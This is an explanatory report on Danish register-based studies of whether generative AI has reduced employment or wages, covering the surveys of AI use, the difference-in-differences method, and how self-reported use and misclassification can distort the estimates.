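# Has generative AI reduced employment or wages? The Danish register studies and the limits of self-reported use

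## The question, the Danish registers and the comparison method

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have been studying how these tools affect jobs and pay. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys of AI use to official monthly records of workers' employers, hours and pay.

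The two main Danish studies differ on employment. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that by December 2024 the earnings and hours of workers who used AI chatbots had changed no differently from those of similar workers who did not. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut staff relative to others either, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, found that by late 2025 employment at firms that first reported using AI in 2023 was about 11% lower than expected, relative to firms that reported no AI use. It found no effect on wages.

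Forecasts differ too widely to help much in choosing between these results. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.07 percentage points over ten years. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the disagreement partly to the limited evidence on the early stages of a new technology.

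### Jobs, hours, wages, earnings and hiring

"Has AI reduced employment or wages?" combines several questions. In a headcount of jobs, someone working ten hours a week counts as much as someone working forty. Hours measure how much work an employer pays for. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, divides a month's paid hours by 160.33 to get full-time equivalents (FTEs), and the central bank's economists also count staff in FTEs. Monthly earnings are the hourly wage multiplied by the hours, so they can fall because the hourly wage falls or because the employer wants fewer hours.

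A firm can reduce hiring by not replacing workers who leave, without sacking anyone or changing anyone's pay. This affects the applicants it would have hired, though they may well have found work elsewhere. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Denmark's central bank saw no clear evidence of an effect on the country's overall employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, inferred that other firms had taken on the workers whom AI adopters did not hire. She did not rule out a later decline or increase in employment.

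Employment can fall short of its expected path without declining. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a set of conference slides on an earlier stage of the central bank study, showed employment growing among both adopters and non-adopters. The question was whether it grew less among adopters.

### Why AI could raise or lower employment

Economists often break down a new technology's effect on labour demand using a framework by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Humlum and Vestergaard apply to chatbots. The displacement effect lowers demand because the software takes over tasks that people used to do, such as copyediting. The new-task effect raises demand because somebody has to check the output, fit the tool into the firm's routines or deal with its consequences. Danish teachers, for example, report spending time detecting homework that pupils had a chatbot write. The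 productivity effect also raises demand, since cheaper production lets a firm lower its prices, sell more and need more people for the tasks the software does not do. Employment rises only if the new-task and productivity effects together outweigh displacement.

The strength of the productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI lets each employee produce 10% more, wages stay the same, and the firm passes the whole saving on in lower prices. If customers buy about 2% more for every 1% off the price, orders grow by 21% and the firm needs 10% more staff. If they buy only 0.5% more for every 1% off, orders grow by 5% and the firm needs about 5% fewer staff. Employment changes by roughly the productivity gain times (ε − 1), where ε, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

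Studies elsewhere do not settle whether AI raises or lowers employment either. In a January 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4% and did not reduce employment in the short run.

The effect on pay is just as uncertain. Pass-through, the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay, depends on who made the gain possible and on how employers set wages. In a competitive labour market, workers whose own skill with a chatbot makes them more productive should earn more, because a rival employer would pay for that skill. A gain that comes from the employer's investment should instead change how many people the firm employs. If employers have some power to set wages, the gain may raise pay for everyone at the firm, and a comparison of users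 with non-users in the same office would miss it. Workers might also accept unchanged pay because the tool makes the job more pleasant.

### The register of employees

Danish employers must report wages to the tax authority at least once a month. Statistics Denmark receives these reports daily and combines them with its business and population registers to produce a register of employees, known by its Danish abbreviation, BFL. It goes back to 2008 and, according to Statistics Denmark's *Employees (monthly)*, covers employee jobs in every sector. Researchers can see the pay, paid hours, occupation and workplace for each job in each month.

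Records of this kind, which show who works at which workplace, are called matched employer–employee data. De-identified personal numbers link the records from month to month, so researchers can follow someone who leaves a firm to the next employer, look at the colleagues who stayed, and trace each person's or firm's path in the years before ChatGPT. The salary data do not depend on people remembering or disclosing what they earn.

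The register is more reliable for some variables than for others. When employers leave out hours or report implausible ones, Statistics Denmark fills in a calculated figure. These figures made up about 15% of all paid hours in 2008 and now usually make up less than 5%. Some employers, particularly in the public sector, do not correctly report which of their sites an employee belongs to. Occupation data are less reliable still. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers for their occupation, the answers matched the register for 87% of respondents overall and for practically all teachers, but for only 69% of those registered as marketing professionals. Firms generally do not update the occupation code when an existing employee changes role. Findings about pay are therefore based on more reliable data than findings about movement between occupations.

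Some effects of AI would not show up in BFL. A salaried employee who now finishes by three o'clock still has the same paid hours. Self-employed freelancers are outside the register unless they also hold a job as an employee, so a firm that replaces its freelance translator with a chatbot looks unchanged. BFL also has no information on who uses AI, so both research teams needed surveys. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, and the central bank's economists used Statistics Denmark's yearly survey of firms about their IT.

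### Why Denmark, and how far the results carry

Danish firms adopted AI early. Bonin and colleagues report in their June 2026 slides that 41% use it, the highest share in the European Union and double the average. Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet*, a September 2026 podcast page, gives 59%. Early adoption matters because employment adjusts slowly, and only firms that adopted AI some years ago have had time to respond.

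Danish employers can also adjust staffing and pay when their plans change. Hiring and firing costs are low, similar to those in the United States, and most workers in the occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard study negotiate their pay with their employer every year. Although 65% of Danish workers belong to a union and collective agreements cover 81%, many of these agreements set only a minimum wage, or no wage at all, and leave the rest to the firm. Practically all software developers under an agreement bargain at firm level, while 96% of teachers have centrally set pay. If pay doesn't change, the pay scale is a likely explanation for teachers but a poor one for developers.

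Humlum and Vestergaard expect their findings to extend to other advanced economies, including the United States. In both Denmark and the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen in several occupations where AI can do much of the work, though this does not establish that AI caused the fall. The findings may not carry over to countries where dismissals are expensive, because AI's effects might take longer to appear in employment records there. Denmark's steady overall employment also depended on other firms wanting to hire the people whom adopters did not, and a country in recession could not count on that. Neither study covers the whole Danish economy. The 11 occupations account for about a fifth of all hours worked, and the central bank's study covers only firms with at least ten employees.

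### Exposure and adoption

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone there uses it. Researchers estimate it from the abilities an occupation requires or from judgments about its individual tasks. Adoption means actual use, as reported by a worker or firm. Humlum and Vestergaard define an adopter as a worker who has ever used an AI chatbot for work. They also look at encouraged workplaces, where employees report that their employer encourages chatbot use. In the central bank's study, an adopter is a firm that first reported using AI in 2023.

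Exposure figures estimate how AI might affect the kinds of work people now do, but they are easily misread as counts of jobs lost. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Denmark's Labor Market* (Renault, 2025), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimates that most Danes will benefit from AI but that around a fifth of the workforce is at risk of displacement.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recalls that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists, since software would soon read scans better. Hospitals adopted the software, yet the United States now has a shortage of radiologists. An ageing population explains part of the demand, so the case does not prove that AI creates jobs. But reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's job, which also includes weighing the patient's history,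 judging urgency and signing the report.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that exposure strongly predicted whether a worker used generative AI, though some workers used it even in the least exposed occupations. Exposure and use are worth separating because they support different comparisons, each with its own weakness.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) uses a comparison by exposure, with the most exposed quarter of occupations measured against the least exposed quarter before and after November 2022. The exposure index predates ChatGPT, so workers cannot have sorted themselves into that ranking because of the chatbot. But the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that hit office work harder than other work after 2022.

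Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation helps separate the effect of AI from other shocks to that occupation, which affect both groups. This requires similar employers to have made different choices about AI, as they did in Denmark. Within an occupation, a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the variation in whether it encourages chatbot use. However, people and firms that choose new tools early may differ from others in ways the registers don't record. The comparison would also miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

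### Comparing changes instead of levels

Both Danish studies build on difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed for adopters with how it changed for non-adopters over the same period. Here is an invented example, with monthly pay in kroner.

| | Before ChatGPT | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 40,000 | 42,400 | +6% |
| Non-users | 36,000 | 37,800 | +5% |

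Comparing only the latest pay of users and non-users can overstate the chatbot's effect, because users earn 12% more now but already earned 11% more before it existed. Looking only at the 6% rise in users' pay can also overstate the effect, because non-users' pay rose 5%. Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-users' rise from the users' rise, which gives an estimate of 1 percentage point.

That point measures the effect of chatbots only if both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without them. Nobody can observe that case, so researchers look at the pre-trend, the path each group was already on. If users' pay had been pulling ahead by a point every two years since 2018, the estimate would only reflect that trend continuing. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore trace the gap month by month before and after November 2022. Bonin and colleagues estimate each firm's own trend from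 2021 and 2022, measure how far the firm later departs from it, and compare those departures between adopters and non-adopters. They still do not claim that AI caused the gap, because a firm may decide on AI and staffing as parts of a single strategy.

The subtraction removes any effect that chatbots have on both groups equally. Suppose chatbots had held down everyone's pay growth by 2 points, so that without them users would have gained 8% and non-users 7%. The estimate would still be 1 point, because the loss shared by both groups cancels out. Economists call this omitted common effect the missing intercept.

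Chance also affects the estimate. People's pay changes for many reasons, such as promotions, new jobs and parental leave, so a different sample would have given a different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. Its width depends on how much outcomes vary between individuals and on how many individuals are in the sample. Earnings changes vary widely in the Danish data, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points over the two years, even among similar workers.

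With that spread, and assuming workers are independent of one another, 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users give an interval of roughly −1.6 to +3.6 points around the estimate of 1. The interval includes zero, so this is a null result, meaning the estimate can't be distinguished from no effect. The data rule out a gain of 5 points or a loss of 3, but not a gain of 2. With only 100 workers in each group, the interval would run from about −7 to +9 and rule out very little. With 10,000 in each, it would run from about 0.2 to 1.8, and the same estimate would count as a small gain.

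The central bank's economists ran into this problem when they repeated their analysis on the same firms' annual accounts, the type of data most studies of AI adoption rely on. The confidence bands ran from roughly −8% to +5%, which is consistent with a sizeable fall, no change or a modest rise. They needed the monthly register to narrow that range.

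## Asking workers and firms whether they use AI

Humlum and Vestergaard asked individual workers whether they use AI, whereas Bonin and colleagues used a yearly survey in which one answer covers a whole firm. An accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT on her own initiative counts as an adopter in the worker survey, but her employer, which has bought no AI tools and may not know she uses one, can answer no in the firm survey.

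### How the worker surveys worked

Humlum and Vestergaard ran their survey with Statistics Denmark in November–December 2023 and again a year later. They used three criteria to choose occupations where chatbots were likely to affect jobs first. An occupation needed at least one task that a chatbot could speed up, according to ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of the tasks in O*NET, a US database of what each job involves. It also had to match a clear set of occupation codes, so that the researchers could find the people who did it, and have enough workers for statistical analysis. The chosen occupations were teachers, journalists, software developers, IT support staff, office clerks, accountants, financial advisors, legal staff, and people working in marketing, HR or customer support. Because one suitable task was enough to meet the first criterion, the list includes teachers, who spend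 much of the day in front of a class, as well as software developers.

The researchers randomly selected workplaces within each occupation, rather than individuals, and invited everyone there who did that job. For example, if they selected an accounting office in Odense, they invited all its accountants. They can then compare several people's answers about the same employer and follow the whole workplace in the register.

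The researchers sent each round of the survey to 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, then followed up with two e-mail reminders and a text message. The questionnaire took about ten minutes, and everyone who finished it entered a lottery. The researchers randomly varied the prize between 1,000 and 10,000 kroner to check whether people who needed a bigger incentive gave different answers. In 2024, about 20% of those offered the smallest prize completed the survey, compared with about 23% of those offered the largest.

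The 2024 round produced 25,241 complete answers from about 7,000 workplaces, between three and four per workplace. Humlum and Vestergaard give roughly the same total for 2023, but their appendix lists only 18,109 complete answers for that round. Adding the 7,012 people who broke off partway brings the total to 25,121. The discrepancy matters little for the main results, which rest on the 2024 round; the 2023 answers mostly identify workers who started using AI early. Teachers and office clerks each make up about a quarter of the 2024 respondents, and journalists about 1%.

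Respondents first confirmed their occupation and rated how important six typical tasks were to their job. Then they marked which chatbots they had used, whether for work or leisure, how often, and for which of the six tasks. Next, they described their employer's policy by choosing one of five options: allowed and encouraged, allowed but not encouraged, not allowed, no policy, or don't know. They also reported whether the workplace had its own chatbot and whether they had taken a course. Finally, they answered questions about benefits, time saved, pay and any extra work. The 2023 round covered only ChatGPT, while the 2024 round covered all chatbots and included much more detail about employers.

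A single use for work is enough to count as an adopter, so the category includes both people who tried ChatGPT once and people who use it all day. About 60% of respondents were adopters in 2024. Because the survey also asks about frequency of use, the researchers can analyze daily users separately.

### What employers did, and who used chatbots

In 2024, 43% of workers reported that their employer encouraged chatbot use. Another 21% said they were allowed to use chatbots but not encouraged to, and 6% said they were forbidden to. The remaining 30% or so reported no policy or did not know of one. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, many employers restricted ChatGPT in its first year because they worried about confidential data and wrong answers. Bans had become rare by late 2024, though some remained in financial advice and legal work.

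Encouragement to use AI varied widely by occupation. In the median marketing workplace, about 84% of staff reported it, compared with 12% in the median workplace for teachers. Legal workplaces also differed widely from one another, with fewer than 4% of staff reporting encouragement in a quarter of them and more than 54% in another quarter.

Some employers also paid for chatbots or training. Among workers whose employer encouraged AI use, 61% had a company chatbot, 39% had received training from the employer, and 29% had both. A company chatbot is often a version of ChatGPT with added data protection or access to internal documents.

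Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation with similar age, gender and experience to see how employer initiatives relate to chatbot use. Where the employer had no such initiatives, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, the figures were 93% and 28%.

Encouragement alone was associated with the largest difference, with 76% of workers having used a chatbot and 18% using one daily. With training alone, 69% had used one, and with a company chatbot alone, 57% had, but neither raised daily use by more than about two percentage points. The gains must overlap, because adding the three separate differences (35, 28 and 16 points) to the 41% baseline would give 120%. Many of the people whom training would persuade to try a chatbot must therefore be people whom encouragement would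 also persuade.

Employers' policies were not randomly assigned, so these estimates do not isolate the effect of encouragement. A firm whose work suits chatbots may have more users and also be more inclined to promote them. Humlum and Vestergaard treat the comparison as descriptive, but it held up when they accounted for the firm's age, size and productivity and for the exact mix of tasks each worker did. It also largely held up when they measured encouragement by what colleagues reported, which guards against the possibility that enthusiasts are more likely to notice encouragement.

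Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use also reported benefits more often. The share reporting time savings was about 9 percentage points higher than where the employer did nothing, and the shares reporting better quality and more creativity were 7 to 8 points higher. This is somewhat surprising, because encouragement could lower the average benefit among users by bringing in people who gain less from chatbots. Either encouragement makes the tools more useful, or employers encourage them where they were already more useful.

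By contrast, users whose employers provided training without encouraging AI use were 6 to 7 points less likely to report saving time. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers may offer such courses more to prevent misuse than to speed up work. Ethics and compliance tasks are more common among workers whose employer has trained them.

Use also varied between groups of workers. In the 2023 round, 55% of respondents had tried ChatGPT and 40% had used it for work. Humlum and Vestergaard used that round in a 2025 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which concluded that unequal adoption was worsening existing inequalities among workers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of their labour market paper, they found that a year after the 2023 round, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation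 to have used a chatbot where employers did not encourage it, and 5 points less likely where employers did.

That version gives 47% use without encouragement and 83% with it. These figures differ from the 41% and 76% above because they also include workers who had a company chatbot or training.

### New tasks and saved time

Some users also reported extra work because of chatbots. Among those whose employer had taken no initiative, 12% did, with 5% doing more of the same tasks, 8% doing new kinds of task, and a few doing both. In workplaces with active initiatives, about 17–18% of users had new kinds of task. Humlum and Vestergaard put the share among all workers, including non-users, at 8.4%.

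Respondents described the new tasks in their own words, and two coders sorted the descriptions into categories. About two-fifths of the AI-related tasks involved producing something with a chatbot, such as a marketing professional prompting it for product descriptions and revising the results. About a third involved checking its output or making sure its use followed legal and ethical rules. Roughly a quarter involved fitting chatbots into the organisation's work, such as developers giving coding assistants examples from their own projects or lawyers writing usage policies. This last kind of work may shrink once the tools are in place.

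Depending on the occupation, between 53% and 91% of the new tasks that respondents listed were directly linked to AI. The others included meeting customers and using freed-up time to take over work. Such a task may be new to the employee but not to the workplace, if a colleague used to do it.

Chatbots also affected people who had never used one at work, though less often. About 4% of these people reported extra work, as did 10% of the teachers among them, largely because pupils were using chatbots. In a comparison of users with non-users, these teachers are in the group meant to show what work would be like without the technology.

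In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85% of users expected to move the time they saved to other tasks, about 30% to put it into the same tasks, and fewer than 10% to take more breaks or leisure. Respondents could choose more than one option. The question began "If AI chatbots save time on a task, do you expect to", so the answers don't show what people did. If people did what they expected, that would help explain how a tool can save time without changing the paid hours that employers report to the register.

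### The firm survey

The central bank's economists used an existing survey. Statistics Denmark asks about 4,000 firms a year about their use of IT, following a format common to the EU. According to its *ICT usage in enterprises*, the survey covers private firms outside finance with at least ten full-time employees. The office includes every firm with 100 employees or more and samples smaller ones by industry and size.

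Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Virksomhedernes anvendelse af AI 2023-2025* (2025), a fact sheet from the government's digital agency, reproduces the AI question. Firms mark the technologies they use from a list that covers analysing text, converting speech, generating text or speech, recognising objects or people in images, machine learning for data analysis, automating workflows, and controlling autonomous machines. Image, video and sound generation was added in 2025. A firm that marks any of these counts as an AI user, so a factory whose cameras spot faulty parts counts the same as an agency that writes its newsletters with ChatGPT.

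This makes the measure broader than generative AI. By the agency's count, 12% of firms used some form of AI in 2023, but only 5% used it to generate text or speech. A year later, the figures were 28% and 18%. The total rose by 16 points and the share generating text or speech rose by 13, which suggests that most firms that adopted AI between the two years started with generative tools.

A researcher can identify a firm as a first-time adopter only if it answered no in one survey and yes in a later one. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, dropped the AI questions in 2022, so elsewhere in Europe there are no answers between 2021 and 2023. A firm that answered yes in 2023 might have started at any point in between, and most of that period was before ChatGPT. Statistics Denmark kept asking, so Bonin and colleagues can separate firms that were new to AI in 2023 from those that already used it.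 They cannot go further back because the framing of the question changed after 2021. The 2021 survey put AI use at 24% of firms, well above the 2023 figure, and it is hard to believe that a third of users gave up AI just as ChatGPT arrived.

The surveys give only an approximate year of adoption. Most of Statistics Denmark's questions refer to January of the survey year, so the 2023 answers describe a month when ChatGPT was barely two months old. In their June 2026 slides, Bonin and colleagues define the 2023 adopters by their status in January 2024, so a firm in this group may have started in February or in December. Any effect that begins with adoption will therefore look more gradual in the data than it was in each firm.

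Later adopters would be easier to find, but they have had less time to change their staffing. They would also be harder to compare with non-users. Bonin and colleagues argue that by 2025 AI had spread so far that the remaining non-users were no longer a credible comparison group.

The surveyed firms differ somewhat from Danish firms as a whole. According to the slides, they average 59 employees and 54% of the firms export, compared with 50 employees and 35% among firms with at least ten employees. Women hold 36% of the jobs in the surveyed firms but half of those in the wider group, probably because the survey leaves out the public sector.

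The two Danish studies cover partly different labour markets. Nearly 80% of the teachers in the worker survey work in the public sector, as do about half of the office clerks, and most financial advisors presumably work in the financial industry. The firm survey covers neither sector. It does cover builders, shops and factories, but most of their staff would not have been invited to the worker survey.

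### From 15% to 59% of firms

Published figures for AI use among Danish firms differ mostly because they cover different years. The table uses Statistics Denmark's figures for 2023 to 2025. The 2026 figure comes from B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026), a newspaper report on new numbers from the agency.

| Survey year | All firms | 10–49 employees | 250 or more employees | Generate text or speech |
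|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| 2024 | 28% | 24% | 63% | 18% |
| 2025 | 42% | 37% | 75% | 31% |
| 2026 | 59% | – | – | – |

Statistics Denmark's own figure for 2023 is 15%, published in *Flere virksomheder anvender kunstig intelligens* (Danmarks Statistik, 2025). Bonin and colleagues also use it. The agency drew its 12% from the same survey and doesn't explain the difference. For 2025, the central bank economists give 41% in their slides and 43% in their working paper.

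The 59% that Danmarks Nationalbank cited on 16 September 2026 is the next year's result from the same survey, and it matches the figure B.T. had reported the day before. A rise of 17 points in a year is steep, but Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of the same size in Finland, to 55% in the spring. Both countries brought in new industry classifications in 2026, which may have slightly changed which firms the surveys cover, but this is unlikely to have produced much of the rise.

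These percentages measure the share of firms that use AI, not the share of Danes who use it at work. A firm with twelve employees counts as much as one with twelve thousand, and large firms are much more likely to be users, partly because they have more departments that might use AI. If each department had an independent 10% chance of using AI, 10% of firms with one department would be users, compared with 65% of firms with ten.

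Among firms that had considered AI but did not use it in 2024, 80% gave a lack of knowledge and experience as a reason, 46% were unsure of the legal consequences, and only 15% thought AI was of no use to them, according to Danmarks Statistik. This is mildly reassuring for a comparison of adopters with non-adopters, since it suggests that many non-adopters had work that AI could have helped with. But a firm without the know-how to use a chatbot may lack other skills that help firms grow.

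### Which firms adopt

A separate Danish survey, reported in *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026), covered private firms with at least five employees. It received 2,326 responses in summer 2023 and 1,907 in autumn 2024. The researchers linked these to register data on each firm's staff in 2022, before most firms could have changed their hiring because of ChatGPT. They asked about generative AI only in the second round, separately from "core" AI (machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition).

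Larger firms were more likely to adopt both core and generative AI, and so were firms that already kept more of their information in digital form. However, the researchers measured digital storage in the same survey as AI use, so a firm may have digitised its records because it was adopting AI. Firms with many university graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more likely to use core AI, while firms with many graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. An engineering company and a law firm may therefore both answer yes to a general question about AI and mean quite different things.

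In the worker survey, however, Humlum and Vestergaard found that large firms were no more likely than small ones to encourage chatbot use, though they were more likely to buy a company version. Encouragement costs almost nothing, whereas buying and running a system has fixed costs that a large firm can spread over more employees. Younger, more productive and privately owned firms encouraged use slightly more often. Firms that were twice as productive were about 5 points more likely to do so.

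Pulito and colleagues also tested how well measures of exposure to AI predict which firms adopt it. Measures based on expert assessments of what AI can do predicted adoption better than those based on patents or on the abilities of language models alone. The weaker predictors include Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, which helped to select the 11 occupations. But the test mainly concerned core AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard identified adopters from the survey answers, not from the ratings.

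The measured share of firms using AI also depends on how AI is defined. In autumn 2024 about half of the firms in this survey used generative AI, whereas Statistics Denmark's yearly survey found 28% using any AI at the start of 2024 and 42% at the start of 2025. Smaller firms were eligible for this survey, and fewer than one firm in five answered, so firms interested in AI may be overrepresented. Pulito and colleagues suggest that some managers may also have counted employees who used ChatGPT on their own. For core AI the share was 31%, but another 23% did not know whether their firm used it. The researchers counted these firms as non-adopters, so 31% is a lower bound.

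## How far self-reported use and time savings can be trusted

Both Danish studies take pay, paid hours and jobs from the registers, so wrong survey answers don't affect those figures. AI use is self-reported, however, and a wrong answer puts a worker or firm in the wrong group, which mixes users with non-users. The data on time savings are the weakest, because no register holds a figure to compare them with.

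### Who answered

About 26% of the workers Humlum and Vestergaard invited in 2024 responded, and 22% finished the questionnaire and belonged to one of the 11 occupations. The invitation described the survey as being about artificial intelligence and job tasks, so it may have appealed more to people who already used chatbots.

The researchers drew the invitations from the registers, so they also have data on the people who did not respond. Respondents were 46 years old on average, compared with 43 for everyone invited. They also had about a year more work experience and earned roughly 3% more. Women made up 56% of both groups. These differences have little effect on the pay comparisons, which adjust for age, gender and experience.

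The registers do not record interest in AI, so they cannot show whether people interested in it were more likely to answer the survey. The randomised lottery prizes help here, because a bigger prize brings in people who would otherwise not have answered. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that the answers did not differ systematically between prize groups. However, reported use at work was about 2 points lower in the groups offered the two largest prizes, and the largest prize raised the response rate by only about 3 points. To lower the average that much, the extra respondents must have been about 15 points less likely to use a chatbot than the people who would have answered anyway. The figures are rounded and noisy, so this is only a hint that the survey overstates use. People who broke off partway were 9 points more likely than those who finished to report using a chatbot for work, which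 hints at the opposite. The prize comparison also gives no information about the 77% who did not finish the survey even with a 10,000-kroner prize on offer.

A low response rate matters more for the estimated share of chatbot users than for the comparison of users' and non-users' pay. If users were more likely to answer, the survey overstates adoption, but the pay data for those who answered are still correct. The pay comparison is wrong only if chatbots affect the pay of people who answer surveys differently from the pay of people who don't. The problem is smaller still for workplace employment, because the registers count everyone at the workplace, including people who didn't answer the survey.

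Company surveys have the same weakness. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one firm, reports on an internal survey about AI tools that 412 employees answered, about 16% of the staff. All but 12 of them (97%) had used an AI tool paid for by the company, but with so few employees responding, that share may not hold for the whole staff.

### Hidden use

Some people who use AI say they don't. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) note that survey estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting, and they tested whether embarrassment could explain the gap. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use, then asked them the same questions about their peers. This method, which psychologists call indirect questioning, relies on people attributing to others what they won't admit about themselves.

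In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas reports that about 60% of the students surveyed said they used AI, but almost 90% said that others did. They typically thought other students used it four or five days a week, while the most common answer about themselves was zero or one day.

The 30-point gap is better read as an upper limit on hidden use among these students than as a direct measure of it. As the US public broadcaster KQED points out, students may be hiding their own use, overestimating that of their peers, or both. A classmate who has ChatGPT open in every lecture is easier to notice than one who never uses it, which could lead students to overestimate how common it is.

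Danish workers have less reason than students to hide their AI use. A student who admits to using AI may be admitting to cheating, whereas few Danish employers had forbidden chatbots by late 2024. Statistics Denmark also ran the survey and promised confidentiality. But some staff whose boss keeps praising AI may claim to use a tool they have barely opened.

None of Humlum and Vestergaard's checks verifies individual answers about chatbot use. The prizes affect who answers, not how honestly they answer. The comparison with the registers covers only respondents' occupations. Colleagues answered questions about their employer's policy but not about each other's chatbot use.

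### Checking surveys against usage logs

Self-reported use can be checked against usage logs, the records that AI companies keep of what people do with their products. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey of students at a US liberal arts college, compares its results with two log studies, one of academic use of the chatbot Claude and one of ChatGPT conversations from undergraduates at another US institution. The patterns were broadly similar. Students at the college mostly used AI to help them learn and to work on text, while the ChatGPT logs contained mainly requests for information, including explanations of concepts, followed by requests to write something. The paper infers that respondents' embarrassment does not fully explain its findings.

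This suggests that users report what they do with AI fairly accurately, but it doesn't show that surveys count users accurately. Logs cover only people who use AI, so comparing them with self-reports would not reveal a student who falsely answers "never". The undergraduates in the ChatGPT study also volunteered their logs, and people with something to hide probably didn't take part.

Finding false survey answers requires a log and a survey answer from the same person, and the log has to cover every tool. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) directly measured how workers at many firms used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and how their working patterns changed. They argue that surveys cannot measure what workers do. Their method avoids errors from memory and embarrassment, but it doesn't clearly measure productivity and covers only one product.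 In the Danish survey, 64% of workers had used some chatbot for work and 29% had used Copilot. Copilot logs alone would have missed more than half of the chatbot users, a larger error than embarrassment is likely to cause.

### What misclassification does to an estimate

Misclassification means counting users as non-users or the reverse. Its effect on a comparison is easy to work out. Suppose that using a chatbot changes a worker's pay by a certain percentage, the true effect. Among the people who report using one, only some really do, so the average pay of this group changes by the true effect times that share. Some of the people who report no use are users too, and their group's average changes by the true effect times *their* share. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

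measured gap = true effect × (share of real users among reported users − share of real users among reported non-users)

Suppose 95% of reported users and 20% of reported non-users actually use AI. The share of actual users then differs by 75 percentage points between the two groups, so a true effect of 4% would appear as a gap of 3%. Likewise, a study that rules out measured effects larger than 2% rules out true effects larger than 2 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.7%.

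Nobody has measured these two shares for Danish workers, so the last two rows of the table use the student figures as an alternative. If 60% of students admit to using AI and 90% actually use it, then 30 of every 40 who deny it are users.

| Assumption | Real users among reported users | Real users among reported non-users | A 2% bound becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Worked example | 95% | 20% | 2.7% |
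| Half of the student gap is hidden use | 100% | 37.5% | 3.2% |
| All of the student gap is hidden use | 100% | 75% | 8.0% |

Only the last row would seriously weaken a null result, and it describes students with a strong motive for secrecy. Much of the hidden use among workers is probably also light, such as a single forgotten experiment, and light use is unlikely to have changed anyone's pay. The Danish design does raise some concern, because Humlum and Vestergaard's main pay comparison uses non-users whose employers don't encourage chatbots, and users in those workplaces have the most reason to hide their use.

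Errors of this kind scale the true effect, so they cannot create one where none exists. They also cannot reverse its direction, as long as real users are more common among reported users than among reported non-users. They shrink the estimate and its confidence interval in the same proportion, so correcting for them would widen the range of effects that the data allow but would not make a null result significant.

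All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated to how people's pay would have grown anyway. Suppose the true effect is 2%, so the worked example gives a measured gap of 1.5 points, but the hidden users are ambitious people who fear looking incompetent and whose pay would have grown 3 points faster than other people's in any case. They make up a fifth of the reported non-users, so they raise that group's average by 0.6 points and the measured gap falls to 0.9. If chatbots had no effect, users would appear to lose 0.6 points. If the true effect were 2% but the hidden users were people whose careers had stalled, with pay growing 3 points more slowly, the measured gap would be 2.1 points, so close to the true effect that the error would be hard to notice.

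Checking pre-trends detects some of this. If hidden users had been pulling ahead since 2019, the monthly data would show reported users losing ground before ChatGPT was released. The check cannot detect a difference in growth that began after November 2022.

### One trial, daily use and unknown start dates

The category "ever used" is coarse even when everyone answers truthfully. Of the 64% who had used a chatbot for work by late 2024, about a quarter used one daily and nearly half used one less than once a week. If chatbots had raised daily users' pay by 4% and had no effect on anyone else's, the average effect across all users would be about 1%, which a study with a 2% margin of error could not detect. Looking at daily users separately avoids this dilution, but the smaller group makes the confidence interval wider.

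The questionnaire also did not ask when people started using chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard measure every user's change in pay from November 2022, so someone who first opened ChatGPT in October 2024 counts as a user for all of 2023. If the 40% who had used ChatGPT for work in the 2023 round roughly reflect all chatbot use at that time, more than a third of the 2024 users had not started by the end of 2023, which would shrink any estimated effect for that year to at most about 60% of its true size. The estimates for late 2024 are much less affected, because nearly all reported users had started by then.

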